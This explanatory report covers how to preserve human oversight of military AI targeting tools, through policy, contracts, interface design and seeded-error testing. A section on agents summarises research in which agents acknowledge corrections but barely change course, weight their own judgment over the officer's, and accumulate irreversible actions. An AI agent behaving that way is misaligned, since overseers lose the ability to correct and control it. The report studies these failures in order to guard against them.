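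Several of its rules address failures that have already come up. Named people must be responsible for contributing factors such as the correctness of training data. Documents made with AI must state that, which might have led US commanders to question the report about the Chinese ship. When a system passes from developers to an operating unit, the receiving senior officer must understand and accept the risk. A limit of three recommendations an hour could easily get lost at that handover. If a system presents unacceptable ethical risks, its development or use must stop until somebody has dealt with them.

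The weakness of the rating is that officials set the level of approval by the residual risk, meaning what remains if the safeguards are "in place and working as intended". Suppose an unchecked tool would cause one wrongful strike a month. If the team assumes that officers will catch 95% of the errors, the expected rate falls to one every 20 months, and a less senior person may be able to approve the project. But nobody has measured that 95% at the start of a project. A nominal human check could therefore reduce scrutiny of the project that depends on it. A cautious team would calculate the rating with and without the human check, and use the higher one until it has results from trials with real officers.

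**Legal reviews** are older than either policy. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges its parties to determine, when they study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain is a party, while the United States is not but reviews its weapons under its own policy. The lawyers need to know what the weapon does and how the force intends to use it, so a vague statement of use weakens the review. A favourable review also doesn't show that oversight will work. A weapon can be lawful when its operators identify targets correctly, but they may lack the time to do so. It can also be unclear whether targeting software counts as a weapon or method of warfare at all.

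| | Directive 3000.09 (2023 text) | JSP 936 | Legal review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Autonomous weapons, with exemptions from senior review | Defence AI, including decision support | New weapons and methods of warfare |
| Who signs before development | Three senior officials | Depends on the risk rating, up to ministers | Government lawyers advise; the state decides |
| Evidence | Design, test plan, preliminary legal review | Ethical risk assessment | Description of the weapon and its intended use |
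| Who can refuse | Any of the three, unless the deputy secretary waives the review | The official or body at the required level | Whoever the state gives that power |
| What overseers can still lack | A definite amount of time | Proof that the human check works | A practical way to catch errors |

None of the three would have preserved the 20-minute requirement on its own. The programme has to present it to the signatory as evidence, and the signatory has to ask what happens if it is missing.

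### What to write into the contract

A supplier builds what the contract pays for. If the limit of three recommendations an hour appears only in the force's internal plan, the supplier may deliver a tool that releases 40 an hour, and can then largely set the price of the extra work needed to change it.

Lugo and Davis find useful terms in a 2025 White House budget office memorandum on buying AI. It supports continued testing after the contract award, government-controlled test data, independent evaluation, a way to return to an earlier version, and performance standards that a new version must meet before deployment. In NSPM-11, however, the White House treats the companion memorandum on AI governance as a rule for systems outside national security. A targeting programme should write the terms into its own contract rather than assume they apply.

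For the invented tool, a clause could read: "The tool shall release no more than three recommendations an hour to each officer. The supplier shall not change this limit without the government's written approval. The government shall have access to all release and approval times." Access to these times matters as much as the limit, because without them nobody can find out whether approvals take 20 minutes or 20 seconds.

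Data rights need the same attention. Lugo and Davis warn that a programme may obtain enough rights to field the first version of a model but not the labels and documentation it needs to retrain it. If reviewers then discover that the tool confuses schools with barracks, the force has no practical way to fix the problem except through the original supplier.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Contracts can also restrict the buyer, as Anthropic's did by limiting the use of Claude for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, which called for terms permitting "any lawful use" to be added to AI contracts within 180 days. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept such terms, but the company refused to give up the two limits.

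On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California blocked the measures that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

In June the government made its position general policy. NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that US forces depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They can grant exceptions of up to a year each.

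The government has a serious argument. Voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon, but not the managers of a software company, and a commander shouldn't discover during a battle that a supplier objects to the mission. The ban on unapproved changes even helps overseers. Without it, officers who have learned where one version of a model goes wrong would face a new version with different errors, and nobody would have told them.

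However, a contract that allows "any lawful use" is only as protective as the law, and no US statute specifies how much human judgment a strike requires. The Pentagon can revise or waive its own directive, but it needs the supplier's agreement to change a contractual limit. The threat of termination may also discourage suppliers from reporting that a customer is using their model for something it does badly, much as analysts may feel pressure not to object.

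The dispute was about who may decide what the model is used for, and neither side's terms would have done much for the people reviewing targets. A ban on fully autonomous weapons does not apply where a person approves each strike, as at Minab, and does not specify how long that person has. A programme still needs a clause that sets a specific review time, such as 20 minutes.

### The case for speed

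All these plans, ratings and signatures take time, and Hegseth's January strategy argues that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". It describes military AI as a race that the faster side wins, and calls for the newest models to be in use within 30 days of their public release. NSPM-11 adds that earlier administrations burdened AI with undue bureaucracy and left forces dependent on single vendors, while competitors developed their own systems with little regard for human oversight. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) reports a similar reason for the new command: the acquisition system isn't keeping pace with the technology.

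The argument is strongest when it concerns lives rather than prestige, because delay also kills people if the existing process is worse. Suppose a force strikes 100 targets a month, two of them wrongly, and a new tool would halve that error rate from 2% to 1%. Each month of delay leads to one more wrongful strike, so a year of extra review leads to 12. If the review lowers the tool's error rate from 1% to 0.5%, it prevents one wrongful strike every two months, and the force has to use the tool for two years to make up for those 12. The calculation leaves out soldiers who might die in the meantime because the enemy had better software.

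But it depends on an error rate that nobody knows until the tool has been tested. If the true rate is 3%, each month of delay prevents one wrongful strike. It also assumes that the number of strikes stays the same, but forces buy these tools partly to strike more. At 400 strikes a month, a 1% error rate means four wrongful strikes, twice as many as before. Supporters could answer, perhaps correctly, that a faster campaign may end sooner, but that is a claim about the war rather than the tool.

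Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned the 90-day deadline on military grounds, asking how the updated directive would prevent autonomous weapons and targeting software from causing friendly fire. He pointed out that the United States could lose access to bases and airspace after an incident, which gives adversaries a reason to provoke one by manipulating hastily fielded systems.

The two sides' written positions are closer than their rhetoric suggests. NSPM-11 requires AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes "and take corrective action as needed". This is close to the definition of human oversight. NSPM-11 also orders standard methods for testing. But it is uncertain whether anyone will have the capacity to check the systems. The Senate committee wants the Pentagon's operational test office to confirm that they work in realistic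 conditions, but the Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

Early oversight work is also some of the cheapest work in a programme. Timing experienced analysts on past cases takes weeks and can be done while lawyers negotiate the contract. If ordinary software enforces the release limit, the limit stays in place when the force replaces the model. A force that replaces its model every 30 days can therefore keep the same oversight plan, but it needs to test whether officers catch each new model's errors. Speed and oversight conflict here, and a force that skips the test should say who accepted the risk.

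### What states have agreed

International rules offer very little guidance to a programme starting today. States began discussing autonomous weapons in 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms, and later set up a group of government experts. In 2019 they endorsed 11 non-binding guiding principles. Under one of them, people remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons, because accountability cannot be transferred to machines, and states should consider this across the weapon's entire lifecycle.

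The UN's New Agenda for Peace set 2026 as the target for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons. Tan attributes the lack of progress partly to disagreement over how to define these weapons. On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments haven't decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

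Programmes that begin now may still be in development when that text appears. A clause that lets the government reopen the design if the law changes would cost little today. The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which grew out of a 2023 summit in The Hague, similarly argued in its 2025 report *Responsible by Design* that forces should build responsibility into these systems from the beginning.

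### Holding early decision-makers accountable

Conn and Bode argue that if early decisions determine what overseers can do, the people who make those decisions should have to answer for them. One tool for this is IEEE's *A Framework for Human Decision-Making*, the nine-stage model that Assaad and Hepworth reduced to four stages. The IEEE framework also includes five activities that recur throughout, and it is meant to help people identify the technical questions behind legal requirements and determine who is responsible at each stage. Suppliers can't be certified against it because it is a white paper, not a standard, and the group behind it lists no standards in development. A programme can still use it to check that someone is responsible for every stage.

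Spreading responsibility over many people can leave no one accountable. If 40 people contributed to a wrongful strike, each can blame the other 39, and a policy that makes "everyone" responsible for oversight invites this. The remedy is to give each decision one owner. For the 20-minute requirement, a named engineer answers for the figure, a contracting officer for keeping it in the contract, an approving official for having seen the evidence, and a commander for observing it in use. A commander who raises the limit to ten an hour answers for that change, but the commander isn't responsible if the limit was left out of the contract.

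This works only if investigators can later tell which decision mattered. Lugo and Davis warn that a team without a record linking each release to its data and model may be unable to tell whether a targeting failure came from hacked code, poisoned data, an altered model or a supplier's component. The engineer who chose the figure may also have left years before the strike, but a signed record of the choice and the reasons for it remains. The record also protects the engineer, because investigators can judge the decision by what was known at the time.

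People held accountable for early lifecycle decisions will usually face milder consequences than someone who fires a weapon. Criminal law generally requires intent or knowledge, and a designer who leaves a date off a screen rarely has either. The consequence is therefore more likely to be a lost promotion, a cancelled contract or a public explanation to parliament. These consequences may be enough to change behaviour, but nobody has shown that they are.

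Commanders raise a different objection, that armed forces depend on one person being answerable for what a unit does, and that a commander who can blame a software team may take less care. The Senate draft reflects this concern by requiring designs that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The UK Ministry of Defence instead emphasises that an AI system's behaviour is "not solely the responsibility of the operator or the duty holder" (the duty holder is the senior person who formally owns the risk).

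The two positions are compatible as long as each person answers for their own decision. A commander who chooses to use a system in a particular place, with particular information, remains answerable for that choice whatever the designers did. But a commander who lacks the knowledge or power to prevent an error has no real choice, and the conditions of Sterz and colleagues rule out blame. Keeping that commander formally answerable mostly protects everyone else from blame.

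Tan describes a case in which a commander's accountability depends on an earlier planning decision. A brigade launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of enemy tanks that aircraft spotted 20 minutes before. By the time the drones arrive, the formation has scattered. The commander approved an attack on the formation, and the current US definitions don't settle whether that approval covers individual tanks thought to have belonged to it. If the drones then attack unlawfully, it is unclear whether the commander is responsible. A planning team could settle this years earlier by requiring the approval to lapse when the formation breaks up. The drones would then have to request new approval or abort, and a commander who told them to continue would clearly be responsible for the result.

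## Design choices that decide what the overseer can see and stop

A contract can guarantee an officer 20 minutes to review each recommendation, but the developers decide what the officer sees on the screen in that time and whether pressing "cancel" still has any effect. Many of these decisions, such as how often to copy a database, look like routine engineering, and the people who make them may never meet an overseer.

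### Data: source, age and links

Joining many sources in one place saves time. US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS, far more than an officer with 20 minutes could search by hand. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalls that analysts used to spend about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it.

Developers must choose whether the tool copies records or queries the original database each time. Copies load quickly and still work when the network fails, while a live query returns the current entry but returns nothing if the network is down. Suppose the invented targeting tool copies its databases at two every morning. A correction that an analyst enters at nine in the morning then does not appear for 17 hours, which breaks the requirement to show new notes within 60 seconds.

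Copying can also hide a record's age. If the screen shows the date of the last copy, a four-year-old entry copied this morning looks as if someone has just confirmed it. A long list of sites with the same "last updated" date is a sign of this mistake. It is easy to fix early in development by storing the date of the last human confirmation separately and displaying that date instead.

When sources disagree, the tool can merge them into one answer or show the conflict. A merged answer is quicker to read and usually loses nothing. But the rare conflict is often the officer's best clue that something is wrong, so a sensible compromise is to merge sources that agree and show those that don't. Whether to link a source at all is a similar choice, as the stranded note about the Minab school showed. Investigators usually discover either mistake after an error, when they find that one of the force's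 own databases had the right answer.

### Data: coverage, and what Maven's record shows

Coverage means the places and conditions that the training data represent. The officer can't see gaps in coverage from the screen, but they affected how well Maven worked. In a 2017 trial in the Middle East, the software correctly identified objects in drone video about 60% of the time after a few days, and about 80% after a little over a week of updates, according to a Defense One report that UAS Vision republished. A Pentagon general quoted by IBTimes UK said the first five days in a new location were so important because there might be more scrub, fewer buildings, or animals that had not appeared in earlier videos.

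Results were worse in Somalia. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of journalist Katrina Manson's book on Maven, reports that more than half of the early detections there were wrong. Special operations troops found the software useless and disconnected it. Yet during one raid it spotted a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

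The problem returned in Ukraine in 2022. The models were not adapted to snow or tanks, so the military had technology companies retrain them overnight, as Manson explains in the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). Retraining in the field makes a model fit its surroundings better, but officers may arrive in the morning to a model whose mistakes they haven't learned to recognise.

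According to figures reported in 2024, Maven was about 60% accurate, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, and its accuracy fell below 30% in poor conditions. CSIS writes that by all accounts the system has improved dramatically since exercises in 2023 and 2024, but gives no accuracy rate, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a newer one. Manson said in March 2026 that automatic target recognition on board drones, a different and harder use, had not been successful.

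A single percentage also doesn't show which kind of error is common. If the software finds 60 of 100 enemy trucks, the other 40 never reach the officer's screen, so checking the screen won't reveal them. If it marks 100 objects as trucks and only 60 are, the officer has a chance to reject the other 40. A programme should ask for both error rates, broken down by terrain, season and sensor.

Even a correct label may leave out what a commander needs to know. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes the 2019 US raid on the leader of Islamic State in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, who said that they were labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm. The label "vehicle" was accurate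 whoever the men were, but it gave the commander no information about them. Developers choose these categories, and "vehicle, occupants unknown" would at least show the commander that the occupants' identity was still in question.

### Model: confidence that officers can use

Many models attach a confidence score to each output. A model is calibrated if these scores match its accuracy, so that about 90 of every 100 outputs marked "90% confident" are right.

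Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, each with a stated confidence of 90%, but only 70 are right. An officer who believes the score expects 10 errors and faces 30, three times as many. In general, if the stated confidence is *c* and the share of correct outputs is *a*, there are (1 − *a*) / (1 − *c*) times as many errors as the officer expects.

| Stated confidence | Actually right | Errors expected per 100 | Errors present per 100 | Ratio |
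|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 90% | 70% | 10 | 30 | 3 |
| 99% | 90% | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 70% | 70% | 30 | 30 | 1 |

The third row is the most worrying. The score is only nine points too high, but the officer faces ten times the expected number of errors, in the group that seems to need the least checking.

Confidence scores that are well calibrated on average can also mislead an overseer. Suppose a model is right on 80% of desert images and 30% of snow images. In a set of 60 desert and 40 snow images, it would get 48 + 12 = 60 right, so a score of "60%" on every image would be perfectly calibrated overall. But an officer reviewing the snow images would find 70 errors in every 100 instead of the expected 40, and because every image has the same score, the officer couldn't use it to decide which to examine first.

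Developers can show the system's confidence as an exact percentage, as one of a few bands, or not at all. A percentage lets officers spend their time where it is most useful, provided someone has compared the scores with known answers under conditions similar to those in use. Otherwise, it is safer to leave the score out. If investigators later find errors concentrated among the "high confidence" recommendations, the developers probably displayed scores that nobody had checked.

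### Model: explanations and warnings

An explanation can help an officer find a mistake, but it can also take up the time the officer needs to find it. In *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026) review research from healthcare, defence and other fields. They warn that demanding explanations can make people trust the output too much, as Kahn and colleagues do in their study of West Point cadets. The review doesn't measure how often this happens.

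The kind of explanation probably matters more than its length. An officer can verify both details in "Classified as a barracks in a 2021 record; latest image 12 days old", whereas a fluent paragraph about the site's military significance encourages agreement without providing specific facts to check. If a language model wrote the paragraph, it could also be wrong, and it may not reflect how the software arrived at the recommendation. If officers later copy the tool's reasons into their approval notes but cannot name a source, that is a sign that the explanations are poor.

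There are two ways to warn an overseer that an image falls outside the operating envelope. Ordinary software can compare the image's region, season and sensor with a list of tested conditions, which is reliable but covers only the limits somebody thought to list. A statistical check can flag images that look unlike the training data, which catches some cases the list misses but raises more false alarms. The model's confidence score is a poor substitute for either check, because it can be very high for something absent from the training data.

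Ahmed and colleagues describe alert fatigue, in which people stop responding to frequent or redundant alerts. If a warning appears on 300 of 1,000 recommendations and only 15 of those 300 are wrong, 95% of the warnings are unnecessary, and officers will soon learn to click past them. Exceeding an important limit, such as the maximum age of an image, should block the recommendation instead of just triggering a warning, as it does in the invented tool.

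### Interface: defaults, order and evidence

In Maven, a user can go from an AI-detected target to a strike order on one screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in a March 2026 presentation quoted by CSIS that this used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. By September, Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" data-analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

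Combining the old systems into one screen saves time and prevents copying errors. But each transfer between those systems gave somebody a chance to notice a problem, even if nobody had designed it as a check. A programme that removes the transfers should find out which ones caught errors and rebuild those as deliberate checks.

**Defaults** determine what happens when the officer does the least. If "approve" is already selected, or one click approves a whole page, agreeing is the quickest way through the queue. Kraus quotes an officer in Manson's book who described rapidly concurring with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Starting with no button selected adds a second per case. Bulk approval might be reasonable for sorting photographs, but it's hard to defend for targets.

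The **order of presentation** matters because an officer who sees the label "barracks" first will look for signs of a barracks in the image. The tool could instead show the image first and reveal the label only after the officer has recorded what the building appears to be. This takes longer, and it doesn't help if the image can't show what the building is. A programme could do this for a random tenth of cases, which would also show how often officers disagree with the tool when they haven't seen its label.

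**Access to evidence** depends partly on how easy the evidence is to open. Officers will probably look at the original image if it opens beside the recommendation, but if it sits in another system with its own password, they will look only when they are already suspicious. Restricting access can be necessary to protect secret sources, but the screen should then show that some evidence is hidden from the officer and name someone who can see it.

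### Do deliberate delays help?

Some designers prevent the officer from approving a target until a set time has passed. Some experimental evidence supports slowing people down. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos gave 199 people a nutrition task with AI advice. Some had to wait for the advice, some had to decide before seeing it and some had to ask for it. Taken together, these designs made people less likely to follow wrong advice than ordinary explanations did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

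The result is encouraging, but choosing ingredients is very different from choosing targets, and the combined result doesn't show that waiting alone helped. A delay gives people time without making them use it. Suppose the "approve" button stays locked for five minutes. An officer under pressure can open four recommendations at once and approve them all when the timers run out. The log will show five minutes for each, although the officer had an average of at most 75 seconds per recommendation. Approvals clustered just after the button unlocks would suggest this is happening.

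It is therefore more promising to unlock the button after the officer completes a task than after a set time. The tool could require the officer to open the latest image and enter the building's current use. Officers can do this carelessly too, but a wrong or empty answer is visible afterwards, unlike five idle minutes. Neither method suits defence against incoming missiles, where a few seconds of delay could kill the crew.

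### Cancel windows

A cancel window is the time between an approval and the moment its effect becomes irreversible. Developers can design a system to release an order immediately, hold it for a fixed period, or use a weapon that accepts an abort command in flight. Immediate release suits a target that is about to move or fire. For fixed sites, a ten-minute hold on every order makes each strike ten minutes later, but the waits overlap, so the force can still carry out as many strikes in a day. Longer reviews would require more reviewers to maintain that rate.

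The hold is useful only if someone might learn something during it. A programme could assign a second person to check the site in those ten minutes, using a source outside the target database. An in-flight abort gives a later chance to stop the strike, but it requires a working link and somewhere harmless for the weapon to go. If cancel commands arrive regularly but rarely take effect, the window is too short or begins too early.

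### Lost links, halting and carrying on

Jamming or terrain can cut military communication links for seconds or hours. Sofia and colleagues point out that some common protocols fail silently in these conditions. An officer could then press "cancel" and not know that the command never arrived. The screen should show how long ago the weapon or unit last confirmed contact.

When a link is down, a system can store messages and pass them on once a path opens. This works well for intelligence updates but can be dangerous for orders. A strike approval that waits two hours for a link may arrive after the situation has changed, so every order needs an expiry time. A cancellation also has to override any approval that was issued earlier but arrives later.

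Designers face a harder choice about what the system should do while its link to the overseer is lost. Civilian safety engineering often makes a machine halt when conditions go beyond the limits its makers tested. Sofia and colleagues argue that in defence, continuing in a degraded state is often preferable, because inaction can itself mean failure. For some systems, such as aircraft with people aboard, losing a function could be catastrophic. They also accept that the law requires people to be able to intervene, override or abort in time, which a lost link prevents.

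Both choices give an enemy something. If the system halts whenever it loses contact, jamming switches it off. If it carries on, jamming removes the overseer. A programme can ease the conflict by deciding separately for each function, for example:

| Function | When the link fails | What this costs |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing new targets | Halt | Officers go back to slower methods |
| Carrying out an approved strike before launch | Halt, and let the approval expire | The target may escape |
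| Keeping an aircraft in the air | Continue, with weapons locked | The aircraft may have to abandon its mission |
| Defending a crewed ship against missiles | Continue within preset limits | More risk to friendly aircraft |

The last row is the most contestable, as the Patriot shootdowns show, and commanders should set those limits before they need them.

Sofia and colleagues want systems to have a bounded fallback for gaps in human control. It should be cautious by default and designed to return control once the connection or the system's confidence recovers. They propose this as an engineering goal and have not tested it on a weapon. An officer who gets control back immediately may have missed an hour of events, so it would be safer for the system to stay within its fallback limits until the officer has read a summary and confirmed taking over.

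### What changes with AI agents

The design choices discussed so far assume a tool that produces a recommendation and then waits. An AI agent can plan several steps, call other software and change its plan along the way. Maven already includes tools for building such agents, according to CSIS, and *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) reports on another. For an overseer, the important decision may therefore fall in the middle of a long sequence that nobody approved step by step.

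Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, describes six ways in which people can lose control of military agents, and proposes a measure against each.

| What goes wrong | Proposed measure |
|---|---|
| The agent interprets an order differently from the officer | Test its interpretation before fielding, including with misleading information |
| It acknowledges a correction but barely changes course | Measure how much its behaviour changes after a correction |
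| It gives its own assessment more weight than the officer's | Flag the disagreement, show the sources and defer to an explicit override |
| Small steps add up to something nobody can undo | Set a budget for irreversible actions, then pause for approval |
| The officer's picture falls behind events | Send regular summaries, and allow only reversible actions if the officer misses one |
| One faulty agent disrupts a whole group | Report odd behaviour to a person, and isolate the agent |

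The second failure is the biggest change from older systems. When an officer cancels a recommendation in the invented tool, the order either stops or it doesn't, and the log records which. An agent, however, can confirm the instruction, produce a revised plan and continue much as before. A working stop button is therefore not enough to show control, and the programme has to measure what the agent does after an officer uses it.

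Sahoo's control score, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the lowest of six measurements. As the score falls, software outside the agent takes away more of the agent's options. Because the restriction is imposed from outside, the agent can't plan around it.

Nobody has tested this on real agents. The paper works through one scenario with invented numbers. Eight surveillance drones watch a river crossing, and an enemy feeds them false sensor data. The score drops from 0.92 to 0.58, the commander resets one drone's assessments, and after 45 minutes the score is back at 0.86. The example shows how the arithmetic is supposed to work. Sahoo acknowledges that the measurements still need calibration and that the operator's workload needs study.

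The paper's arithmetic is inconsistent. At the worst moment in the scenario, one drone carries out only 40% of a correction. The paper divides this by a target of 60% and enters 0.67, although elsewhere in the scenario it enters the undivided figure. Entering 0.40 here would have lowered the overall score to 0.40 as well, on the border of a stricter level of restriction. The budget is also flawed. The share remaining is one of the six measurements, and a score below 0.6 limits agents to reversible actions. An agent would therefore reach that limit after using just over 40% of its budget, and could not use the rest unless the commander topped it up. A programme can use the six failures as prompts for its hazard analysis, but should not copy the thresholds.

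Sahoo also warns that an enemy could deliberately lower the score to make the agents restrict themselves. This is the same problem as jamming, except that the enemy uses false data instead of radio noise.

### Why the integrator often decides

Few defence AI systems come from one company. The integrator is the organisation that joins components from several suppliers and fits them into the force's existing procedures. Maven's integrator is Palantir, and Central Command used Claude through Palantir's platform (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*). Users can share the role. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the 18th Airborne Corps worked with technology companies to put Maven into operation.

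The integrator has so much influence because information gets lost between components. A detection model may produce a label, a confidence score and the date of the image. If the integrator passes on only the label, the officer can't see the score and date needed to judge it, even though the supplier has done its job properly.

Errors also add up across components. Suppose one component finds a building, another matches it to a database record and a third summarises the evidence, and each is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent and any error spoils the result, the whole chain is right about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). An officer who sees only the last component's "90%" will expect 10 errors in 100 results, when the chain produces about 27. Every supplier has met its contract, and only the integrator is in a position to notice the combined error rate.

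Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) argue in *Integrators at War* that public debate overlooks integrators because people tend to blame either a design fault or user error. Their historical example is Japanese naval codes in 1942. The mathematics behind such codes can be sound, but users repeated the same codewords for places, which helped American codebreakers identify Midway as the next target. They argue that better integration would have included training users to vary the codewords.

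They also say integrators may fail to speak up because senior officers and politicians can overrule them, or dismiss those who work as outside consultants. They recommend involving integrators from the start, training them for the role and setting minimum standards for their responsibilities. The paper is conceptual and concerns decisions to go to war, where mistakes are harder to verify than in targeting. But integrators in targeting are in much the same position, between developers who don't know the mission and users who don't know the software.

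Integrators don't always have the power to decide. Manson attributes the poor results of target recognition on drones partly to the difficulty of fitting the software to many types of aircraft. Algorithms arrived late, and some companies preferred their own to Maven's. A programme office can give integrators more authority by listing the information every component must pass on, such as the source, the date of the last confirmation, the confidence score and any conflicting record.

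More than 100,000 people now use Maven (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), so one default setting can affect all of them. The Pentagon also never wants to depend on a single language model again. When several models feed the same screen, a 90% score from one may not mean the same as a 90% score from another. The integrator then has to put the scores on a common scale or tell the officer which model produced each summary.

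## Testing oversight before fielding and after every change

A programme has to test the officers and the software together to find out whether officers notice the date of each image and press the cancel button in time. A design review can only confirm that the screen shows the date and that the button exists.

### Setting up the trial

The invented targeting tool recommends fixed military sites, at most three an hour to each officer. Its testers should choose ordinary officers from the units that will receive it, including some who have only just finished the course, rather than the enthusiasts who helped design the screens, who would do too well. The officers should work full shifts, because results from the first hour may not hold in the seventh. Some should work at night, and all should work at the pace planned for operations, with a commander waiting for answers.

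The testers plant known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the genuine cases to see whether officers catch them. The hazard analysis supplies good candidates, such as a barracks that has become a school or an old record with a misleadingly recent date. Some seeded errors should be omissions, where the tool leaves out a conflicting report that the officer can find only in another source. Officers may be told that the trial contains seeded errors, but not how many or where. If a third of the cases are wrong, officers will be far more alert than in real service, where perhaps one case in 50 is wrong. The testers can measure this effect by planting fewer errors in some shifts and comparing the results.

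Testers should randomly assign some officers to a comparison group that judges the same sites from the same evidence without the tool's recommendations. Suppose officers with the tool catch 80% of the seeded errors. If the comparison group judges 95% of those sites correctly, the tool's labels are probably leading officers into mistakes they wouldn't otherwise make. If the comparison group judges only 60% correctly, the tool is helping.

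| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Errors caught | Seeded errors rejected or put on hold, out of all seeded errors |
| Correct advice rejected | Sound recommendations rejected, out of all sound recommendations |
| Time taken | Minutes per case, for each hour of the shift |
| Actions stopped | Simulated strikes halted before impact, out of all that should have been |

The first two measures should be read together, because an officer who rejects everything catches every error. For the last measure, testers can wait until a simulated strike is under way and then report that families live at the site. They should count every such report, including those after which nobody pressed the button.

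IDA, a research institute that supports Pentagon testing, also recommends assessing people's training, attitudes, mental workload and fatigue, because any of these may explain why a person and a machine fail as a team.

### How many errors to plant

Even if officers catch every seeded error, their true miss rate could be above zero. If they miss a fraction *p* of errors and the misses are independent, the chance that they catch all *n* seeded errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the miss rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. For small *p*, the limit is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

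| Seeded errors, none missed | 95% upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Showing a miss rate below 1% takes about 300 seeded errors with no misses, about 475 with one miss, or about 630 with two.

Without seeded errors, the trial would be much longer. If 2% of natural cases are wrong, the officers would have to review about 15,000 to see 300 errors. At 20 minutes each, that is 5,000 hours of work, and somebody would also have to re-check all 15,000 cases to find the errors. If one case in ten contains a seeded error, 3,000 cases and 1,000 hours are enough.

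Few groups will catch all 300 seeded errors. The West Point cadets switched to wrong advice about 8% of the time, on a simpler task. If officers miss 30 of the 300, their true miss rate probably lies between 7% and 14%. A safety case based on a 95% catch rate would then be wrong, and the team would have to change the design, the staffing or the claim.

The calculation is also too optimistic when a few officers see many seeds each, because a careless officer is likely to miss several. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of seeds by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number each officer sees and *r* measures how similar one officer's results are to each other. If ten officers see 30 seeds each and *r* is 0.1, the 300 seeds count as only about 77 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 4%. If 60 officers see five seeds each, the limit is 1.4%. A programme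 should therefore recruit more officers before it writes more seeds.

The limit applies only to the kinds of error in the trial. If the testers divide 300 seeds equally among six kinds, each kind has 50, and the upper limit for any one kind after a perfect result is 6%.

### Starting before the software exists

A full trial needs a nearly finished tool, by which time changes are expensive. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose looking for failures between people and AI during design. ("Left" means earlier on a project timeline.) Their method has five steps:

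1. Draw the activities of the person and the machine side by side.
2. Mark each point where one passes something to the other.
3. Apply a general list of possible failures to each point.
4. Rewrite those failures for the particular system.
5. Trace the causes and effects of each one through the diagram.

For information that goes from machine to person, the list includes questions about accuracy, bias and how the system reports uncertainty. It also covers whether the same input always gives the same answer, whether a small change in the input changes the answer a lot, and whether performance declines gradually at the edge of the intended conditions. The analyst also considers whether people might ignore the output or use it for something the designer never intended.

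The worked example is an invented AI assistant that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. It was inspired by an incident in December 2023, when a controller with a heavy workload missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after it declared a fuel emergency. One possible failure is a recommendation that the controller can't understand in time. The controller might ignore the assistant from then on, or accept its advice without understanding it. Larwood and colleagues say this failure could come from unusual data or from a recommended sequence that keeps changing in response to small changes in the input.

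This is an analysis on paper, with no trial and no evidence that it finds more problems than other methods. It overlaps with STPA, but its questions are more specific to AI and are easy to turn into seeds. For the targeting tool, the question about small changes could become a test that shows officers the same site twice, in slightly different images that lead to different labels.

A programme can try these seeds early with a mock-up, in which a tester prepares the recommendations by hand and the officers review them on a simple screen. A test with twenty officers and five seeds each is too small to establish a miss rate below 1%, but it may still reveal that nobody looks at the image date, at a stage when moving the date takes almost no work.

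### What the Pentagon's guidance asks for

The Department of Defense has guidance for testing both during development and in realistic operations. For testing during development, its guidebook *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) lists human systems integration and calibrated trust among the areas to cover. Human systems integration fits a system's design, staffing and training to its users, and calibrated trust is trust that matches the system's reliability. The guidebook presents testing in these areas as critical to avoiding costly rework.

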